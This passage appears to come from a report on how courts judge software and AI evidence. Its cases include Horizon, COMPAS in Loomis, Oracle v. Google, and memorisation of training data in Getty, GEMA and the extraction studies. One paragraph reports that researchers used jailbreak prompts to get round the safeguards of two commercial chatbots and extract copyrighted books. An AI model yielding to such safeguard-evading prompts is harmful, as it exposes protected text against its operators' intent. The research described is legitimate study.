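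Testing can also miss a rare bug. If a bug affects one sample in 1,000, a study of 300 independent samples has about a 74% chance of containing no affected sample. Someone who reads the code might find the bug in an afternoon, or at least see which unusual samples to test. Reading the code also shows whether the version in the laboratory matches the one in the published study, as the dispute over FST showed.

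A program can follow its design correctly and still be wrong if the design uses a poor model of how DNA behaves. In 2023, William Thompson, an American scholar of forensic evidence, described a federal case in which two programs analysed the same DNA. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave a ratio of at least 1.2 million in favour of his being one. Much of the gap came from different choices about how to treat faint signals. Reading the code line by line could locate those choices, but only experiments on similar samples could show which choice was better.

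A judge choosing between source code and test results as evidence should ask what the defence is objecting to. The code should settle a claim that the program departs from its published method, but if the defence says the method fails on faint four-person mixtures, the court needs test results on such mixtures. Cybergenetics was right that reading every line of code is a poor way to measure accuracy, but Pickett's lawyers wanted to know whether the program followed its published method, which they couldn't learn from accuracy figures.

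### Did the Federal Circuit misunderstand Java?

Critics think the Federal Circuit got the technology wrong in *Oracle v. Google*, the dispute over Android's use of Java, even though all the evidence was available. In 2014, the court overturned Judge Alsup's ruling on the declarations. It reasoned that Java's designers could have named and arranged the commands in many other ways, so their selection was creative and copyright could protect it.

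Many programmers objected that the court had treated an interface like any other code. Once programmers have learned that a certain command finds the larger of two numbers, a new system can respond to that command only if it uses the same name and takes its inputs in the same form. The interface's designers could have chosen many other names, but Google had to reuse theirs if it wanted programmers to be able to use the commands they already knew. On this view, the court considered the designers' choices rather than Google's because it didn't understand what an interface is for.

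The literary comparisons in *Oracle v. Google* didn't help, because a programmer has to type Java's commands exactly, while a novelist never has to reproduce another author's phrases to make a new book work. Oracle's brief opened with an imaginary author who copies the chapter titles and topic sentences of a Harry Potter book and then paraphrases the rest. The court observed that copyright can protect the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* even though it consists of short phrases.

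The ruling can reasonably be defended. The opinion distinguishes declarations from implementing code and describes both correctly. The judges measured creativity from the original author's position because they thought the law required it, and they considered compatibility relevant to fair use, not to whether the code could be copyrighted. They also noted that Google had not made Android compatible with existing Java programs. Google wanted to benefit from programmers' familiarity with the commands, and a judge can understand this and still think Google should pay for it. The Supreme Court later ruled on fair use without deciding whether the Federal Circuit had been right about copyright protection.

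Whether the ruling was an error is therefore disputed. Without it, Google would have won at that stage, in 2014. But no test can show that the judges were wrong in the way that Fujitsu's records contradicted the Post Office. The court also had plenty of help from Alsup's explanation, the expert testimony at trial and a brief by computer scientists. In *Altai*, the judges accepted a neutral expert's explanation, which pointed towards a legal test they were willing to adopt. The Federal Circuit heard a similar explanation but took a different view of the law.

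### Four ways of going wrong

These cases involve several different failures, and most of them combine more than one.

| Type of failure | Example | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the mechanism | That nobody outside the branch could change its Horizon records | Questioning the Fujitsu staff who made such changes |
| Misleading analogy | That accounting software fails as visibly as a traffic light; perhaps also that commands are like a novelist's phrases (contested) | A software engineer asked where the comparison breaks down |
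| Wrong default assumption | That Horizon's figures were right unless the subpostmaster could cast doubt on them | A rule requiring the Post Office to produce its error records first |
| Withheld evidence | Horizon's known bugs; FST's unpublished function | An early order for error logs, version histories and source code |

Withheld evidence did the most damage in the Horizon cases, and it made the other failures harder to correct. Misra's judge could not have learned about a bug in an undisclosed note through training, but he might have learned that every large system has a record of known errors and that a trial about reliability shouldn't start without it. A neutral expert would have needed the same record. The default assumption mattered most when the defendant had no expert, as in Castleton's case, although there it came from the law on signed accounts.

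Most of the courts that accepted Horizon's figures had never heard a good explanation of why the figures might be wrong, so judges' lack of understanding of computers explains these cases less well than one might expect.

### Why the known cases can't give an error rate

Nobody can calculate how often courts get software wrong, because the number of mistakes and the number of cases in which a mistake was possible are both unknown. Courts don't record which judgments depended on software, and guilty pleas and settlements leave little to examine.

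Known mistakes are also a poor sample for estimating how often courts err in software cases. The Horizon errors emerged because hundreds of people had the same complaint and a funder was willing to pay for their lawsuit. A single customer with a faulty bill would probably have lost without anyone discovering the error. Suppose researchers knew of 20 mistakes in 10,000 software cases. The total would be 40 mistakes (0.4% of cases) if people discover half of them, but 2,000 (20%) if they discover one in a hundred.

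Even the Post Office convictions don't provide a reliable count of mistakes. Parliament quashed them as a group because nobody could trust the evidence. All of the convictions were unsafe, but some defendants may really have taken money, so the number of imaginary shortfalls is unknown. The total would also vary because people disagree about whether contested rulings, such as the Federal Circuit's, were mistakes.

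A useful estimate of how often courts get software evidence wrong would require a random sample of finished cases, including uncontroversial ones. Independent specialists would re-examine the technical evidence with full access to the software and its error records, without knowing who had won. That would be expensive, and for many older cases it is already impossible because the companies have deleted the software versions the courts relied on.

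## Mistakes and disagreements about machine learning

Anyone re-examining finished cases about machine learning would first have to decide what counts as a mistake. Fujitsu's own records proved the Post Office wrong about its Horizon software. But with a trained model, two competent engineers may accept the same measurements and still disagree about what to call the result or which measurement matters most. A judge who sides with either engineer may choose badly without making a technical mistake.

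### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a stolen car and evading the police in 2013. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, Judge Scott Horne received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. ProPublica's *Wisconsin court warning labels needed scores rating risk future crime* reports that Horne cited the COMPAS assessment when he called Loomis "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison.

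COMPAS is far simpler than a language model, but its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. Horne saw three bar charts, each with a score from 1 to 10. The scores rank a person against a comparison group, so an 8 means a calculated risk higher than that of about 70% of the group, not an 80% chance of reoffending. Neither Horne nor Loomis could see how much weight the program gave to each answer. An expert for Loomis testified that the court didn't know which state the comparison group came from.

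The appeal judges knew little more. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Shirley Abrahamson recorded that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court turned down Northpointe's offer of an amicus brief, though Abrahamson thought the court needed the help.

The court upheld the sentence because Horne had relied on other, independent factors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. But it required reports with COMPAS scores to caution judges that Northpointe won't disclose its method, that nobody had validated the scores on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many black offenders as high-risk. The reports must also state that such tools need continual re-checking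 as populations change and that Northpointe didn't develop COMPAS for sentencing. Judges can't use the score to justify a longer or shorter sentence, as Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* explains, but they may use it when considering alternatives to prison or the terms of probation.

The Loomis opinion is weakest on accuracy. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the court reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record. Checking them protects him only against wrong inputs. If the formula gives too much weight to a first arrest at a young age, the score can be misleading even if every answer is true. The justices knew that the weights were secret, so this looks more like a gap in their argument than a false belief about the software.

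They also stressed that COMPAS predicts how people with similar histories behave, and can't identify which of them will reoffend. The same is true of every prediction. A probation officer who thinks that young men with drug problems usually reoffend also relies on group data, and probably nobody has measured that officer's error rate.

The caution about race reflects a disagreement between specialists. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims can be true of the same scores.

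| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with a score | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People whom the tool rates high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who do reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who don't reoffend but had a high-risk rating | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each. But a member of group A who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in the other group. Mathematicians and computer scientists soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't give both groups equally reliable ratings and the same rates of false positives and false negatives. An expert can explain this choice, but the court has to decide which kind of equality the law requires.

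The *Harvard Law Review*'s unsigned comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the cautions would make judges more sceptical, because they don't indicate how strong the criticisms are and judges can't assess the tools for themselves. This is a good objection, because a judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions can't tell whether to treat a score of 9 as a 7 or to ignore it. Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) concluded that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The court could have ordered a validation study on Wisconsin offenders, or made the state produce one before using the scores again, which would have given judges more information than a warning that no such study existed.

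### What experiments find in the weights

Courts have asked the harder question of whether a generative model, which produces text or pictures, contains copies of its training data. Researchers can test the factual part of this question, but the answer also depends on what the law means by a "copy". Most of the cases are about copyright, but they are among the first in which judges have had to describe what is inside a model's weights. A developer sued over an injury could quote those descriptions.

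*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the fullest account for lawyers. Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, and Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients by July 2026. Both helped run some of the experiments they rely on.

Lemley and Cooper explain that a language model doesn't keep documents in separate places as a database does. Its weights usually make many continuations of a text plausible. A model has memorised a passage when training has given that particular sequence an unusually high probability, so that the model continues the passage much as its author did. Repetition in the training data makes this more likely. Engineers generally can't point to the weights that hold a passage because finding them is an open scientific problem,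 and Lemley and Cooper stress that the companies aren't hiding the answer.

Researchers therefore look for memorisation by trying to extract training text from a model. In a study first published in 2025, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on published books. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They didn't need to run the model thousands of times, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They repeated this at short intervals through the book.

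If each correct token has a probability of 98.6%, the model will reproduce all 50 tokens about half the time, because 0.986 to the power of 50 is about 0.5. At 87% per token, it will succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. Even that is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that simply wrote good English and had an even chance of choosing the right token at each step would get 50 in a row about once in a thousand trillion attempts.

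The first version of the study found that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, would reproduce passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. For an earlier Meta model of similar size, the figure was 4.4%. The researchers later searched for the most probable text instead of drawing tokens at random. Starting from a snippet of the opening, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences came from formatting or American spelling. The model also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

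A token with a probability of 87% is always the most probable choice. Software that always picks the most probable token will therefore reproduce a passage of such tokens every time, even if drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities would reproduce it only once in 1,000 tries. How often a model "recites" a book thus depends partly on a setting that doesn't change the model's weights.

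The same method failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote a different story in a similar style. It named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned, so the weights held some information about the novel. They apparently didn't hold its text, or not in a form anyone has managed to extract. Failure to extract a work is weaker evidence than success, because better methods keep finding text that older ones missed.

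Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their operators add filters and don't release the weights. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long stretches of books from four of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first needed a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not. They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. In March 2026, another team found that fine-tuning a model on some books could make it reproduce other books from its earlier training. This evidence is less direct because fine-tuning changed the weights.

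A judge who states that models keep copies of all their training data, or that they never keep any, is mistaken. Lemley and Cooper warn that even a statement about one model may be wrong if it covers all of that model's training data. Published estimates of how much training text language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, and each figure depends on the model, the data and the extraction method. To find out whether a model memorised a particular book, a court needs to see tests of that book.

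Some researchers think the results of extraction experiments depend too much on who writes the prompts. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the picture comes partly from the reconstruction software. Lemley and Cooper answer that the model itself generates the text, with no second system supplying it, and that a well-designed test rules out the prompt as the source. Their answer is convincing on the facts, but it doesn't settle whether the law should call a set of probabilities a copy.

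To decide whether a model contains a copy of a book, a court can ask how much of the text the user has to supply to get the book out. Microsoft Word can produce every Harry Potter book, but only if the user types in all the text, whereas a user can open a book stored in a computer folder with just the file's name. Llama 3.1 70B needed a snippet of text to produce Harry Potter, so it is close to the folder in this respect.

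Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only when the work is straightforward to extract, a prediction they call unsatisfying as policy. Works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of random attempts will be the hardest cases. If one reply in 1,000 matches a novel, a judge who says the model contains the novel may also have to say that it contains the other 999 replies, most of which nobody has ever written.

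### Getty in London and GEMA in Munich

Courts in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers a week apart in November 2025. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion makes images from written prompts. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't tie the training to the UK, and its claim about particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

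The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Under English law, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that it didn't matter whether the finished weights held any pictures, because Stability had copied pictures to make the weights.

Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that both sides agreed the model's weights stored no visual information from the training images. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore didn't have to test the point. Her judgment includes an explanation that the weights don't directly store the pixels of billions of images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. She held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy of the copyrighted work, and that this model never had. She called the weights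 "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

It is wrong to say that image models in general keep only "patterns and features" in their weights. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion, generated 500 images from each picture's caption, and found close copies of about 100 of the pictures. This is roughly three in every 10,000 of the pictures most likely to be memorised, so the result is consistent with the model having kept no usable trace of any Getty photograph.

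Neither side seems to have had much reason to correct the description, since Getty's legal argument didn't require the weights to store anything and Stability benefited from saying they stored nothing.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". GEMA said the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI answered that its models reflect statistical patterns and don't store specific texts.

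In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court compared lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's replies to simple prompts. It decided that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It also drew on published computer science research, which had described memorisation for years. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user as reproduction under copyright law. The lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across many weights, but the court considered this irrelevant because the model could still produce recognisable lyrics. The law firm CMS sees this as the key step in the court's reasoning.

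German courts can appoint an expert, but the Munich judges seem to have relied on the parties' accounts, the outputs and the research. Their inference that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics was sound, because song lyrics appear on many websites and a model is therefore likely to memorise them. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%.

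The court also used the research to decide what OpenAI ought to have known. Bar and Bench reports that the court found the company at least negligent because it had known about the memorisation risk since 2021. A court in an injury case could likewise use published studies of bad medical advice to conclude that a developer could have foreseen the danger.

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
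|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Makes images | Writes text |
| Disputed works | Photographs from Getty's collection | Lyrics of nine songs |
| What the sides told the court about the weights | They agreed that the weights stored no visual information | They disagreed about whether the weights stored the lyrics |
| Evidence from outputs | Getty had dropped its claim about them | ChatGPT had produced recognisable lyrics |
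| Legal question | Is the model an "infringing copy" that someone imported? | Is memorisation a reproduction? |
| Answer | No | Yes |

Differences in evidence seem to explain most of the split between the two courts. Smith would have struggled to describe the weights as she did if Getty had shown her a set of prompts that returned its photographs. The Munich judges would have had little basis for finding memorisation if GEMA had produced no lyrics from the model. The kind of model matters too, because a popular song's lyrics may appear word for word on thousands of pages, while most stock photographs probably aren't repeated that often.

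The claims before the London and Munich courts differed more than the legal definitions of copying did. The London court had to interpret a rule about imported articles, while the Munich court applied the ordinary right to control reproduction. English copyright law covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". Either definition could include text that exists only as numbers.

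There is still disagreement about the law. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive directly should count as reproduction. A court could accept every measurement in the Munich case and still agree with him. It could hold, for instance, that copying happens only when the chatbot writes out the lyrics, so a developer whose filter blocked them would not infringe.

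### The appeals and the Gemini case

The Court of Appeal in London heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. If the agreement about the weights stands, the judges may only have to decide whether something can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy. Getty could then win without proof that Stable Diffusion had memorised any photograph, and a newspaper might easily misreport the ruling as a finding that models store pictures.

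Lemley and Cooper note that the Munich decision is also under appeal. The same judges have since extended their reasoning to Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Conventus Law reports that they found that the model reproduced six compositions by memorising them. The judges also applied US law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

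The EU's highest court may eventually have to resolve the question, but its first case on generative AI is poorly suited to doing so. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion, which doesn't bind the court, on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wants the judges to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible, partly because there's no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already called the Hungarian court's questions "factually murky".

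Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discusses training at length but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he thinks an EU exception for text and data mining usually allows training. The developer must have had lawful access to the works, and the owner must not have opted out in machine-readable form. The Munich court had decided that the exception didn't cover training that left memorised lyrics in the model. The two views partly conflict over how far the exception reaches, but not over how models work.

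In the Gemini case, it is useful to distinguish what the model learned in training from what the chatbot looks up. Gemini can search the web when a user asks a question, fetch a news article and base its answer on it. The reply may then include a sentence copied from the article, even if that sentence was not in the model's training data. This looks the same as memorisation to the user, but an expert can often tell them apart by switching off the search and asking again. The ginkgo customer's expert would have to do something similar, because her chatbot may have taken its bad advice from the shop's product catalogue.

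Szpunar treats the two separately and concentrates on the search. According to Cornelißen's summary of the opinion, a publisher's rights protect the wording of an article but not the news in it. A legally relevant reproduction occurs if the chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or if its answer follows the wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. A judge can apply the second test by comparing the two texts, without deciding anything about the model's weights. Google would be responsible if such use was part of its business model or if it failed to take the precautions expected of a careful operator.

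### Collages, compressed files and schoolchildren

American judges have mostly approached these questions through analogies. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, lawyers for a group of artists called Stable Diffusion a collage tool. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October and asked the artists to explain what they meant by "compressed copies" of their pictures. After they amended their complaint, he allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024. He thought the model might contain the works as mathematical representations, and that this did not bar the claims at such an early stage.

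Stable Diffusion generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the prompt and the model's weights. It doesn't look up any pictures, so a collage, which is made by cutting pieces out of particular pictures and sticking them together, is a bad description of the process. The analogy is more accurate for the few images that the model has memorised, but even then the model may reproduce a whole picture instead of assembling pieces.

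The term "compression" is harder to dismiss. The artists' amended complaint quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, as saying in 2022 that the company had squeezed 100 terabytes of data, about 2 billion images, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. By those figures, the average image took up about 50,000 bytes before training, and the model has only one or two bytes for each. A byte can store a single letter, so the file can't hold all the pictures, or even recognisable thumbnails of them all.

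But the average tells us little about any particular image. A model could store 1,000 complete pictures of 50,000 bytes each in 50 megabytes, which is between 1% and 3% of the file. Mostaque said the file could "create" what people had seen the program make. People could easily go from that to the false claim that it can *recreate* every picture in its training data.

Computer scientists also use "compression" in a precise sense that doesn't involve stored pictures or texts. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it takes to record a text with the model's help. Lemley and Cooper defend the word on this ground, while accepting that lay readers may think of ZIP files. They also adapt the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, adding that most of the picture is blurry but the memorised parts are sharp. This is probably the best of the analogies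 for a judge, because it leads to the right question, which is whether the model has memorised the disputed work.

In June 2025, Judge Alsup compared training with human learning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He reasoned that people draw on books they have read when they write, and they don't pay the author each time they remember one. He wrote that the authors' fear of competing books was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*, because teaching a child to write doesn't create a product that anyone can use to generate countless competing works in very little time.

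The comparison with a human reader partly fits models that have absorbed grammar and style without keeping a text, as the result for *Sandman Slim* illustrates fairly well. It fails for the Harry Potter result, because almost no reader could recite 304 pages, and a company can't duplicate a reader's memory on thousands of servers. The law also doesn't treat a person's memory as a copy, however exact it is, whereas weights on a disk are at least in a physical object.

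This weakness affects Alsup's reasoning less than it may seem. The authors didn't claim that Claude had given their books to users, and Alsup assumed in their favour that the model kept compressed copies. He made the comparison when considering whether the purpose of training was fair. But it could mislead a later court that read it as evidence that models retain only what people retain.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned a different kind of system, a legal search tool. Ross Intelligence trained it on material that a contractor had based on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from existing court opinions and didn't write anything new. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that this training wasn't fair use, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. He noted that the case did not involve generative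 AI. The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court in Philadelphia, also distinguished the case from ones involving generative AI in September 2026.

The distinction is sound for what users receive. Ross's tool could only return court opinions, so it couldn't show a customer a Westlaw summary. A chatbot can write its own summary, which may support the claim that it made something new, but it may also reproduce someone else's. A court comparing the effects on the market would need to consider both possibilities.

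It is much less helpful for deciding what training does. A search tool built with machine learning also has weights, and they may hold detailed information about its training text even if the tool cannot write that text out. To decide whether training itself leaves a copy behind, a future court would need evidence about the particular weights in both kinds of case.

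## Whether teaching and experience make judges more accurate

Even good evidence about a model's weights is useful only if the judge can tell a sound test from a flawed one. Researchers can't tell from known mistakes how many judges have this skill, so they have asked judges to explain scientific ideas, shown them studies with deliberate flaws, and checked whether judges with more training or experience face fewer appeals or reversals. Very little of this research concerns machine learning, but an expert testing the ginkgo chatbot could easily make the mistakes planted in those studies.

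### What judges can explain

In the best-known survey, *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) asked 400 American state judges, mostly by telephone, about the factors that the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert* for assessing an expert's method. They sampled at random within groups of judges, in proportion to each group's size, so the answers should represent state judges better than volunteers' answers would.

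Large majorities of judges called the factors useful. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to a test that could prove it wrong. About as few understood error rates. Roughly seven in ten could explain peer review, and roughly eight in ten could explain general acceptance. Those two factors depend on what other scientists think, which may be why judges found them easier.

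A telephone interview is a harsh test, because a judge who can't define falsifiability on the spot may still ask an expert whether anyone has tried to prove the theory wrong, and in a real case the lawyers' briefs would explain the term. The answers are also about 25 years old. The result for error rates is harder to excuse, because a judge who doesn't know what an error rate measures is unlikely to notice when a company quotes the wrong one.

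Judges also struggle to use error rates they are given. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges, who assist the main trial judges, a puzzle based on *Byrne v Boadle*, the flour barrel case. In the puzzle, a barrel has broken loose. Barrels break loose 90% of the time when workers secure them carelessly and 1% of the time when they secure them properly, and workers are careless one time in 1,000. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident.

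Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those break loose. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those break loose. So only 90 of the 1,089 loose barrels, about 8%, were secured carelessly. The judges had to choose among four ranges for this percentage. Of the 159 who answered, about 41% picked the right one (0 to 25%), and nearly as many picked the highest (76 to 100%). The same arithmetic applies when a safety filter flags a conversation as dangerous. If dangerous conversations are rare, most of the flagged ones may be harmless even though the filter seldom makes a mistake.

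Judges became stricter with experts after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes how Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill searched reported opinions from before and after the decision. The chance that an expert's reliability came up rose from 68–71% in the four years before to 76–89% in the four years after, and judges more often found the expert unreliable. But stricter judges will exclude more good experts as well as more bad ones, unless they can tell them apart.

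### Studies with deliberate flaws

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges could recognize flawed research. They asked Florida judges to read about a psychologist's study and decide whether to admit it as evidence. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about a version with one of three flaws. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

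Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and their decisions did not depend on whether the study was sound or whether a journal had published it. Scientific training did affect how they rated the study's quality. Judges with some training gave the sound study higher marks than untrained judges did. They also gave lower marks to a study with a confound, meaning that two things changed at once, so nobody could tell which one mattered.

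| Flaw | How it could arise in the ginkgo case | Did training help judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Confound | The expert adds the instruction about pharmacists and switches to a newer model at the same time | Yes |
| No control group | The expert counts dangerous replies with the new instruction but never tests the chatbot without it | No |
| Experimenter bias | The pharmacists grading the replies know which set-up produced each one | No |

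The middle row is surprising, since a missing comparison seems the easiest flaw to spot. The admission result may understate how well judges could tell sound studies from flawed ones. So few would admit even the sound study that quality could make little difference to their decisions, and some may have thought that jurors didn't need a psychologist at all. Kovera and McAuliff also didn't assign judges to scientific training, so the trained judges may already have been more interested in science.

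The judges had only a written summary, without a lawyer to point out the flaw. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a lawyer can help, but that a rival expert may not. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera found in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony whether or not the study they had heard about was sound. In 2015 Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that mock jurors became better at noticing a missing control group when the lawyer's cross-examination explained why one matters. This supports the party method only where the lawyer understands the science. But the ginkgo customer's lawyer may never have questioned a software expert.

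Critics worry that jurors will believe anything a neutral expert says. Nancy Brekke and colleagues tested this in 1991 with a simulated rape trial and found no sign that mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert undue weight. In 2012, Christopher Robertson and David Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical malpractice trial. In some versions, one of the experts had reviewed the case without knowing which side was asking. But here, having such an expert roughly doubled a side's odds of winning. The results may differ because the studies used different cases and described the expert differently. Neither experiment shows whether jurors would catch a neutral expert's mistake, which matters more for a court deciding whether to appoint one.

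Risk scores like the one in *Loomis* are closer to AI evidence. In an experiment published in 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a fictional defendant, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one, even though the risk information was the same for both. Teaching these judges how the score worked might not have helped, because they seem to have been inconsistent about what it was for.

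### An economics course and its effects

Experiments can't show what judges do in real cases, with lawyers and consequences. Researchers can study this through Henry Manne's economics courses, because hundreds of federal judges took them and then returned to deciding cases.

In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Baye and Wright collected 714 antitrust rulings from 1996 to 2006 and recorded which ones a party had appealed. They classified 222 cases as complex because the rulings used at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economist", and the other 492 as simple. Parties appealed about half of the complex rulings and a quarter of the simple ones.

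They also appealed 22.7% of the rulings by judges who had taken a course and 35.5% of the rest. Baye and Wright then allowed for differences in the year, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the region. In simple cases, the appeal rate was still about 10 percentage points lower for trained judges. In complex cases, they found no benefit. They concluded that basic economics probably helps judges with simple cases, while difficult ones may need advanced training or a court-appointed expert. (No judge in their sample had appointed one.)

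This conclusion is sensible, but the sample is too small to establish it. Trained judges wrote only 97 of the rulings. With the full set of controls, chance could fairly easily explain the result for simple cases. For complex cases, the data are consistent with anything from about 15 points fewer appeals to 32 points more, so training could have helped as much there as in simple cases. Judges also chose whether to attend, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ability or curiosity. Baye and Wright had no direct measure of either, though they checked that the result didn't depend on the party of the president who had appointed the judge or on whether the judge had a postgraduate degree. Wright taught at George Mason University, where the centre that ran the courses was based.

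Baye and Wright treat an appeal as a sign that the judge probably got the economics wrong, because economists advise the parties. But 67 federal appeal judges had taken the basic course by 1990. A company has less reason to appeal if the judge who ruled against it learned the same economics as the appeal judges, whether or not that economics is right.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied how the course changed judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. They compared judges who attended in different years, because judges who attended already differed from those who didn't. The course filled up quickly and took applicants in order, so the exact year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also largely assign cases to judges at random.

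After the course, appeal judges voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Appeal judges also used more of the vocabulary of economics, but they didn't use more statistical language, and later judges didn't cite their opinions more often. The course clearly influenced the judges who took it, but Ash and colleagues found no sign that it made them better at handling numbers.

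The sentencing result is the most interesting one for anyone planning a course on AI, because criminal law wasn't a major part of the syllabus. The increase for drug crimes was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect this to the teaching of Milton Friedman, an instructor who wanted to legalise drugs. If they are right, judges picked up their teachers' outlook and applied it to cases that the course had barely covered. The organisers also invited liberal economists, but one regular instructor recalled that these economists were given topics where their politics made little difference.

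In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies had begun to shift before the course, so some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The result also depends on giving each judge's year equal weight, regardless of how many cases it contained. The abstract of Ash and colleagues' 2022 draft reported more lenient antitrust rulings, but the abstract of the version published in 2026 omits this finding. The antitrust results in the manuscript are mixed and come from very few cases.

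These figures do not show whether the rulings became more accurate. An agency that loses more often may have deserved to lose, and whether more prison sentences are an improvement depends on whether one thinks there were too few before. A two-week course may also matter less than years of earlier education. Cao (2020), in *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court*, analysed the language of federal trial judges' decisions from 1932 to 2016 and linked differences in their economic reasoning to whether they had attended law schools with many law-and-economics scholars. This analysis of judges' writing also does not measure whether their decisions were correct.

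### Practice in patent cases

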